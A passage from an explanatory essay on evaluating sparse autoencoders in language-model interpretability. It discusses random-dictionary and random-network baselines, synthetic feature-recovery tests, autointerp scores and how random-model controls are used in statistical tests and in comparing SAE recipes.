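and for all 73,728 latents together it is at most about 5 × 10⁻³¹⁶. They conclude that the baseline must work by combining nearly fixed random directions through "vanishingly small adjustments".

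The calculation shows that practically no latent can point exactly at a given feature. Even to reach a cosine of 0.8 with the feature, a latent would have to start with a cosine of at least 0.28, about 13 times the typical random value. So Korznikov and colleagues are right that the dictionary won't contain close matches for the network's features.

But a latent can be far from a close match and still have learned a lot. A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees, which is hardly a vanishingly small adjustment. Several latents can also combine to represent a feature more accurately than any of them does alone. If k latents each add the same 0.6v to different starting directions at right angles to one another, their average has a cosine with v of

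0.6 / √(0.36 + 0.64/k)

This is 0.6 for one latent, 0.83 for four and 0.92 for ten, because the random parts largely cancel. The SAE could use groups of this size, since 160 latents are active at a typical token. If v represented football, all ten latents could be active on text about football and receive the same accurate description.

The constraint also doesn't apply to the encoder, so the latents could still learn when to be active even under a much stricter limit. Korznikov and colleagues tried other limits but did not report autointerp scores for them.

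Korznikov and colleagues chose 0.8 partly because of how an ordinary JumpReLU SAE trained. After 5% of the training steps, it already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most dictionary directions were still close to their starts. After 10%, it explained 82%, and the cosines between the directions and their starts were concentrated near 0.8. They see this as a sign of "lazy training", in which small changes to the starting weights produce most of the improvement. Much of the improvement does seem to come early, but by the 10% mark a typical direction could already have had a cosine of 0.6 with something it had learned.

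The geometry shows that the constraint allows the soft-frozen latents to learn the network's features, but it doesn't prove that they did. A researcher could check by subtracting from each soft-frozen direction the component along its initial direction, then comparing the remainder with the dictionary of the fully trained SAE. All the SAEs began with the same random weights and received the same data in the same order, so the natural comparison is between latents that started in the same direction. If many remainders pointed the same way as the fully trained directions, the two SAEs would have learned much the same thing. Cosines of about 0.02 between them would instead support Korznikov and colleagues' argument.

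### Finding known features in synthetic data

In their other main experiment, Korznikov and colleagues generated vectors from features they had chosen, then trained unconstrained SAEs on those vectors to see how many of the features the SAEs would find. This experiment doesn't depend on what a constrained SAE can learn.

Each 100-dimensional vector was a sum of about 20 active features, out of 3,200 features with random directions. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so their settings matched the data. Korznikov and colleagues looked for the dictionary direction closest to each true feature and generally counted a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 as a match.

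When all features were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK found three of the 3,200. TopK found 99.9% of them, so the task was possible.

In a more realistic version, some features were up to about 20,000 times as common as others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features, and the other three found only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

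The low count in this second version makes the failure look worse than it was. Korznikov and colleagues drew the features' frequencies evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻⁵·⁵ to 10⁻¹·². The most common 9% therefore have frequencies above about 0.026, and their share of all feature activity is

(0.063 − 0.026) / 0.063 ≈ 0.59

An SAE that found exactly these features would have found most of what was active at a typical moment. One that found only the most common 7% would have found about half. The result with equally common features is more worrying, because three designs reconstructed the data fairly well without finding any substantial part of its structure.

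Features probably interfere with one another more in the synthetic data than in the real network. With 20 active features in 100 random dimensions, the other 19 disturb the reading of any one feature by about √19 × 0.1, or 0.44 of its typical strength. With 160 active features in 2,304 dimensions, the figure would be about 0.26. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that they also simplified the data by making features occur independently, and they expect realistic correlations to make the task harder.

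Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with more structured correlations, using two levels of sparsity for each design. TopK again came closest to the true features. They report that the other designs matched the features poorly despite high explained variance. For example, BatchTopK with 20 active latents explained 80% of the variance, but the average best cosine similarity between true and learned features was 0.32.

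Within this benchmark, explained variance was still a good guide to which SAEs had found the features better, although a high value did not guarantee that an SAE had found them. In 27 of the 28 pairs among the eight SAEs, the SAE with higher explained variance also had the higher average cosine.

The synthetic test shows that an SAE can reconstruct its inputs well without learning the correct features, even when it trains without constraints. This gives Korznikov and colleagues' doubts some support that does not depend on the soft-frozen decoder. The test provides no direct evidence about autointerp, because its vectors don't come from text.

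### A more cautious conclusion

The first version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* appeared in February 2026. Its abstract concluded that SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms" and reported that they recovered only 9% of the true features in the synthetic test, without mentioning TopK's better results. A short summary posted with the paper described SAEs as "barely better than random baselines".

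The revised abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, which also appears in the ICML 2026 conference listing, limits the finding on synthetic data to three of the four designs. Its conclusion is now that current evaluation metrics are "insufficient to certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features". The numbers for interpretability, probing and editing did not change. Heap and colleagues had similarly narrowed their claim about random networks a month earlier.

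The experiments support the revised conclusion better. An SAE whose dictionary directions are unlikely to match the network's features can still get an autointerp score of 0.88, so a score that high does not show that the directions match. The experiments don't support the claim that SAEs are barely better than random, because the baseline with a random encoder scored much lower and the baseline that scored 0.88 had learned a great deal.

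Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train all three baselines with the same data and settings, evaluate them on the same metrics, and repeat the training with several seeds where possible. They also advise reading the gap on each metric separately instead of giving the design a single pass or fail. For autointerp, the comparison with the frozen encoder is the most informative, because the score measures the encoder, which is trained in the other two baselines.

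### A task on which random dictionaries do much worse

Yang, Meng and colleagues (October 2026) found a clear advantage for learned latents in a different kind of test. In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, they used SAEs to find the same item in two databases or formal languages. For instance, they took a mathematical problem written for the proof-checking program Lean 4 and searched for the same problem among those written for another program.

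Their method runs a language model on each item and records the average activation of every latent. It then multiplies each latent's average by a weight that depends on how rare the latent is:

weight = log(N / (1 + n))

Here N is the number of items in a reference collection and n is the number of those items on which the latent is active. The method sets negative weights to zero. In a collection of 1,000 items, a latent active on all of them has a weight of zero, and a latent active on nine has a weight of 4.6. The method ranks the candidates by the cosine similarity between each candidate's weighted list of latents and the original item's.

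Yang and colleagues used an SAE with 131,072 latents on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. For comparison, they applied the same weighting to a random dictionary of the same size and sparsity. They measured most results by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 if the correct match comes first, 0.5 if it comes second, 0.1 if it comes tenth, and so on, averaged over all items. Some of the results:

| Matching task | Random dictionary | Learned latents |
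|---|---|---|
| Lean 4 to Metamath | 0.146 | 0.661 |
| Lean 4 to HOL Light | 0.349 | 0.898 |
| Lean 4 to Isabelle | 0.865 | 0.961 |
| Arabic to English terms | 0.425 | 0.722 |
| Mouse to human anatomy | 0.788 | 0.886 |
| Programs in different languages | 0.417 | 0.464 |

Learned latents did better than the random dictionary in all 14 comparisons in the table. The advantage was small where the two systems look alike, as with Lean 4 and Isabelle, and very large where they use different notation. The random dictionary also did worse than the network's own activations on every task, so projecting the activations onto random directions lost useful information.

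The advantage of learned latents depended on the weighting. Without it, their score for matching Lean 4 to Metamath fell from 0.661 to 0.095, below the weighted random dictionary's 0.146. Yang and colleagues explain that the weighting removes latents that are active on almost everything, which would otherwise hide the more specific ones. A random dictionary benefits less, probably because its rare latents are less likely to correspond to anything specific that two versions of an item share.

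This is good evidence that training an SAE produces something a random dictionary lacks, but it doesn't contradict the autointerp results. The matching method uses only the latents' activations, so its random dictionary is more like the frozen encoder than the soft-frozen decoder. The frozen encoder also did badly in autointerp. An SAE with a soft-frozen decoder might match items nearly as well as a fully trained one, because its encoder also learns when each latent should be active.

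## What does a random-model control prove, and how should it be used to compare sparse autoencoders?

A random-model control tests whether a high autointerp score is evidence that an SAE has found something the network learned. If SAEs score just as high on a network that has learned nothing, a high score can't be evidence of learning. But a score on a random network, high or low, isn't enough to judge whether the SAE is good.

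### Why an equally high score is weak evidence

An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose a researcher thinks an SAE's latents are equally likely to represent features the network learned or to reflect only structure that an untrained network would also have. Suppose also that 80% of SAEs whose latents represent learned features score above 0.8.

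If only 5% of SAEs on random networks score above 0.8, such a score raises the probability that the SAE has found learned features from 50% to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.05), or 94%. If 75% of them do, the probability rises only to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.75), or 52%. The descriptions may be equally accurate in both, but their accuracy is strong evidence of learning only in the first case.

Without a control, the researcher has no estimate of that 5% or 75%. The score for guessing can't replace the control, because a random network's activations still depend on the text.

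### Salmon, saliency maps and probes

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any case in which researchers run a full analysis on a system known to lack the relevant mechanism and still get an explanation.

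*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, made the argument well known in machine learning in 2018. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier. Some of these maps still looked plausible after the classifier's weights were randomised, so looking plausible was not evidence that a map explained what the classifier had learned.

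A method can depend on the weights and still be unreliable. *The Dead Salmons* cites work from 2019 that constructed images to change a classifier's saliency map arbitrarily without changing its output. Sensitivity to randomisation is therefore a minimum requirement for a method that claims to explain learning, and meeting it doesn't show that the explanations are correct.

Correcting for the number of tests removes the salmon result, but it would not help with autointerp scores, because the scores on random networks are far above chance and so are not statistical flukes. *The Dead Salmons* describes this harder case, where an effect is large compared with chance but not compared with a random network, and demonstrates it with probes.

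In one experiment, the researchers trained linear probes on BERT's activations to predict whether a film review was positive or negative, then did the same for 100 copies of BERT with new random weights. The probes on the trained network did much better than guessing at every layer, but the researchers could not statistically distinguish them from the probes on the random networks at any layer.

In another experiment, probes identified each word's part of speech. Only probes on the middle layers of the trained network did significantly better than probes on the random networks. The other layers still contained information about parts of speech, but much of it was already in the token embeddings and remained after the random layers. Comparing the probes with guessing would have credited the layers with information that was already in their input.

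### A p-value from random networks

To turn the comparison into a statistical test, *The Dead Salmons* proposes applying the same method to B random networks and calculating

p = (1 + number of random networks scoring at least as high) / (B + 1)

If training had no effect on the score, the trained network's score would be like one more draw from the scores of the B random networks. Each of the B + 1 networks would then be equally likely to come first, so the trained network would come first by chance with probability 1/(B + 1). This is the smallest p-value the test can give.

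For example, suppose an SAE scores 0.86 on a trained network and 0.78, 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81 on four random ones. None of the random networks does as well, so p = 1/5 = 0.2. The p-value would be the same if all four had scored 0.5. Four random networks cannot give a p-value below 0.2, and it takes 19 to reach 0.05. If one of the 19 matches the trained network, p rises to 2/20, or 0.10.

The test is this coarse because it uses only the order of the scores. If researchers assume that scores on random networks follow a bell curve, the same five numbers give a p-value of about 0.01. But four scores are too few to check that assumption, so researchers should report the gap and the individual scores along with any p-value.

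A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that trained and random networks score the same. Suppose that random networks' scores follow a bell curve, and that the trained network's score is drawn from a curve with the same spread but centred two standard deviations higher. The trained network will then beat all 19 random networks only about 56% of the time.

Training more SAEs on the same trained network doesn't increase B, because B counts random networks. Extra SAEs make the trained network's average score more precise, but the researcher must also average over the same number of SAEs for each random network. Otherwise the test compares an average with noisier single scores.

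Testing many layers separately, each at the 0.05 threshold, would repeat the mistake of the salmon analysis. A simple correction for 12 layers divides the threshold by 12, which then takes at least 239 random networks to reach. If the researcher instead decides in advance to average the scores over all 12 layers, 19 random networks are enough, because each network contributes only one number.

A random-model control for SAEs requires training new SAEs on each random network, so even 19 networks take a lot of compute when the model is large. At the roughly 70 hours per version that Heap and colleagues needed for Pythia-6.9B, 19 random versions would take about 1,330 hours on one GPU. *The Dead Salmons* argues that such tests need not take much compute, since many methods require no retraining, but this doesn't apply to SAEs. A researcher who can train SAEs on only three or four random versions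 can still report the size of the gap, but should not present it as a significance test.

### What a clear gap leaves open

If an SAE scores much higher on the trained network than on many random ones, training the network must have changed something that affects the score. This is evidence about the SAE's latents as a group, so some of them may still be single-token latents that a random network would also have produced.

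A gap between the trained and random models' scores also doesn't show that the network uses what the latents represent. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction with an example from neuroscience. Researchers can tell what category of object a person is seeing from activity in many parts of the visual system, but activity in only some of those parts predicts how the person will categorise the object. Similarly, an SAE could find information that the network has learned but that doesn't affect its output.

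Incompatible explanations can also fit the same network equally well, which *The Dead Salmons* considers the deeper weakness of interpretability research. Two SAEs with different latents could both beat their random controls by a wide margin, and the controls would then give no reason to prefer either set.

### Objections to the control

One objection to this control is that random networks still preserve the identity of the input tokens. An SAE that finds this information may be describing the network faithfully, as Heap and colleagues acknowledge, and if so, its high score is correct.

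This objection is a good defence of the SAE, but it doesn't make the score evidence of learning. If an SAE can score 0.84 by faithfully describing what a random network does with its input, a score of 0.84 on a trained network may have the same source. The objection does rule out the stronger conclusion that autointerp finds patterns where there are none. The noise-input control tests that conclusion better, and its scores were close to chance.

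Karvonen and colleagues caution that most SAEBench metrics are meant for comparing SAEs on the same network, so using them to compare a trained network with a random one can mislead. This is a serious problem for metrics such as targeted probe perturbation, but less so for autointerp, because guessing gives the same score on both networks if the test has the same mix of passages.

A control is still needed when comparisons are restricted to one network, as Karvonen and colleagues advise. Two SAEs on the same trained network can differ in how many single-token latents they have, and the one with more may score higher for that reason alone. The scores would then be weak evidence of which SAE had found more of what the network learned.

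A trained and a random network can have the same average score but different latents, so equal averages show only that the average can't distinguish the networks. The remedy is to compare the full score distributions and look at the latents themselves, which still requires a random network.

*The Dead Salmons* does not require a control for exploratory interpretability research, which generates hypotheses instead of testing them. A researcher can browse latents for ideas without training an SAE on a random network, but she needs the control once she claims that the latents show what the network learned.

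### Which random network?

Researchers can randomise a network in several ways, and each control answers a different question because it keeps different things from the trained network.

| Control | What stays the same as in the trained network | What a gap in scores may reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Step-0 | Architecture and vocabulary | Learning, or a change in the size of the weights |
| Matched Gaussian, new embeddings | Also the mean and variance of each weight matrix | Learning in the embeddings or the layers |
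| Shuffled weights | Also the exact values in each matrix, if shuffled within it | The learned arrangement of the weights |
| Matched Gaussian, trained embeddings | Mean and variance in the layers, and the embeddings themselves | Learning in the layers |
| Noise input | All the weights of the layers | A consistent link between tokens and activations |

The noise-input control only checks that the scoring procedure doesn't reveal the answers. It doesn't test for learning, because its layers are fully trained.

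Among the other controls, the treatment of the embeddings matters most, and a third experiment in *The Dead Salmons* shows why. The researchers trained probes on Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. They scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, so they already contained considerable geographic information. When they were passed through layers with random weights, R² fell to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was statistically clear by the end of the network. Comparing the trained model with a control whose embeddings were also random would have combined what the embeddings had learned with what the layers added.

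Embeddings can store more than associations between words. Heap and colleagues cite Zhong and Andreas (2024), who trained only a transformer's embeddings, left its other weights random, and found that it still learned to carry out surprising algorithms. So if an SAE scores well on a network with random layers and trained embeddings, the score may reflect what the embeddings learned. Researchers need to randomise the embeddings too if they want to test whether the SAE has found anything the network learned, but should keep the trained embeddings if they want to test whether it has found something the layers learned to compute.

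A random model whose weights match the trained model's in size can still differ from it in other ways. For example, a matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 2) doubles the length of every vector. Shuffling its entries can produce a matrix with rows (2, 2) and (0, 0), which maps every vector onto a single line. The shuffled matrix stretches activations differently, and stretching can make sparse reconstruction easier. Researchers could keep the stretching the same by multiplying each trained matrix by a random rotation on either side, although this would change the individual weights.

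*The Dead Salmons* also lists controls that take much less compute, including a random rotation of the activations at the layer under study. For SAEs, this doesn't test what the network learned. If Q is the rotation and a researcher trains a new SAE on the rotated activations Qx, the SAE can learn rotated directions and be active on the same text as before. If she keeps the old SAE, its encoder computes

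f(W_enc Qx + b_enc)

This is the same as leaving the activations unchanged and replacing the encoder matrix with W_enc Q. It randomises the SAE instead of the network, so it is a random-dictionary baseline.

Partially trained networks are a more informative addition. Pythia's developers published versions of each model from different stages of training. If an SAE's average score hardly changes from the first stage to the last while its latents come to depend more on context, the average does not reflect most of what the network learns.

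### Comparing two SAEs

Suppose a researcher wants to choose between two SAE recipes, A and B. A recipe includes the design, the number of latents, the sparsity and the training settings. She trains an SAE with each recipe on a trained network and on a random one, and gets these invented scores:

| | Trained network | Random network | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE A | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| SAE B | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.13 |

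A leads by 0.03 on the trained network, which would be more than sampling noise in a benchmark with 1,000 latents per SAE. But it leads by 0.14 on the random network, which has learned nothing. Whatever causes that lead, such as a tendency to produce single-token latents, could also explain the smaller lead on the trained network. The raw ranking is therefore weak evidence that A captures more of what the network learned.

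Ranking the SAEs by margin instead would be misleading. It would put B far ahead, but a low score on a random network does not make an SAE better. Suppose the researcher changes recipe B so that training fails completely on random networks but still produces exactly the same SAE on the trained network. The random-network score falls to 0.50 and the margin rises from 0.13 to 0.33, although the SAE she would use has not improved.

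Less extreme versions of this could easily happen by accident. Researchers usually tune a recipe on trained networks, so its settings may work poorly on random activations. On the random network, B might leave many latents inactive or mix several tokens in each latent. Either fault could increase B's margin.

A perfect SAE could even have a negative margin, which would put it last in a ranking by margin. For example, it might score 0.98 on a random network, where it learns one latent per token, but 0.85 on the trained network, where it learns abstract latents that are harder to describe.

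Dividing the margin by the room for improvement doesn't solve the problem. The formula

(trained − random) / (1 − random)

gives 0.02/0.16, or about 0.13, for A and 0.13/0.30, or 0.43, for B. A lower score on the random network still raises the result.

For probes, *The Dead Salmons* treats the trained network's gain over random networks as the quantity of interest. This makes sense when researchers apply the same kind of probe to every network, because the gain then reflects a difference between networks. When the recipes differ too, the gain also depends on how well each recipe performs on random activations.

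The control is better used to calibrate each score. Recipe A scores 0.84 on a random network, so its 0.86 on the trained network is little evidence of learning. Recipe B scores only 0.70 on a random network, so its 0.83 is better evidence that training affected the result. The researcher knows more about the source of B's score, but not yet which SAE is better.

What she needs to know is how the latents of each SAE differ on the trained network. Suppose single-token latents score 0.94 on average in both SAEs. The following two cases would produce the same overall scores:

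| | Share of single-token latents | Average of the other latents | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, SAE A | 60% | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Case 1, SAE B | 20% | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Case 2, SAE A | 20% | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Case 2, SAE B | 50% | 0.72 | 0.83 |

In case 1, B's share of other latents is twice A's, and their descriptions are more accurate. In case 2, A has the larger share and the more accurate descriptions. The scores on the random network could be 0.84 and 0.70 in either case, so we can tell which case holds only by looking more closely at the SAEs on the trained network.

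### A protocol for the comparison

The following procedure would make a comparison between A and B much more informative:

1. **Choose the claim and the control before scoring.** For a claim about anything the network learned, randomise the embeddings and layers and match the size of the weights. For a claim about what the layers compute, add a version that keeps the trained embeddings. Include the noise-input control to check the scoring procedure.

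2. **Use the same recipe on both networks.** This means the same text, number of training tokens and number of latents. For SAEs with a sparsity penalty, match L0 instead of λ, because the effect of λ depends on the size of the activations. If the recipe was tuned on the trained network, tune it equally carefully on the random one.

3. **Repeat the training.** Use several random networks and several SAE seeds on each network. If each SAE's average varies with a standard deviation of 0.007, as in the earlier retraining example, A's margin of 0.02 could be due to chance. Training five SAEs on each side instead of one lowers the margin's standard deviation from 0.010 to 0.0044.

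4. **Score both sides in the same way.** Use the same explainer, scorer and rules for choosing passages, with positives from the whole range of activation and both random and hard negatives. Report how many latents could not be scored.

5. **Report the distribution of scores.** Give the share of latents in each range and show some randomly chosen latents from both networks.

6. **Repeat the analysis without single-token latents.** Remove latents that respond to one token wherever it occurs, but keep those that respond to it only in certain contexts. Low token entropy alone can't separate the two.

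The second step matters because training problems can reverse a comparison. In an early version of SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues found that ReLU SAEs had less feature absorption than other designs, but after they improved the training method, ReLU SAEs had the most. They traced the earlier result to a high percentage of latents that were never active. A training method that works badly on random networks could distort the control in the same way.

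Unscored latents can also bias the comparison. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, 258 latents on Pythia-160M had at least one activating passage in the Pile, but only 143 had at least ten. If most of a random network's latents each respond to one rare token, requiring ten passages might exclude them and leave only the latents for common words.

The same work proposes a stability check that fits the fifth step. Researchers repeat the scoring with different random passages, then calculate the intraclass correlation and the overlap between the lists of top-scoring latents. The correlation should be at least 0.5, and the overlap should be at least twice that expected by chance. If a recipe fails this check, researchers shouldn't rely much on the scores of the particular latents they report.

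Removing single-token latents in the sixth step leaves a smaller sample. If they make up 60% of the latents, a researcher who wants 1,000 others has to sample about 2,500. She should also apply the same rule to the random network. If the random network's remaining latents score close to chance, single-token latents probably explained most of its high average. If they still score well, something else, such as spelling or common pairs of tokens, is also producing high scores, and she needs to account for it before attributing the trained network's remaining latents to learning.

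The control has to use the same network architecture and text as the comparison. Heap and colleagues report that random networks scored relatively low for small models such as Pythia-70M, and that the gap between random and trained networks narrowed for larger ones. A large gap on a small model may therefore not hold for a large one. They also suggest that language differs from board games because individual concepts in language are rare and the sparse structure of text corresponds to meaning. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare.

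If B still scores higher than A across seeds after the sixth step, the researcher has good evidence that B's context-dependent latents are easier to describe accurately. To claim that they are also more useful for explaining the network's behaviour, she would have to change their activations and measure the effects.

### How common are these controls?

Heap and colleagues call for routine randomised baselines, and their experiments come closest to this protocol. But their main comparison uses averages that include single-token latents, and they didn't set out to compare SAE designs.

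SAEBench compares SAE designs, but its random-model test covers only TopK SAEs. The test therefore can't show how much of the difference between, say, a TopK and a Matryoshka SAE would remain on a random model.

Gerasimov and colleagues included a random GPT-2 in their study of stability. Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE rather than the model, so their baselines are not random-model controls.

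It is unclear how many recent SAE papers use a random-model control. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* reviews the literature on SAE evaluation, but it doesn't count such papers or discuss the control. Its minimum reporting checklist requires the corpus, the sampling method, the number of draws, the explainer and at least one measure of stability. A paper could meet all five requirements without testing its SAE recipe on a random network.
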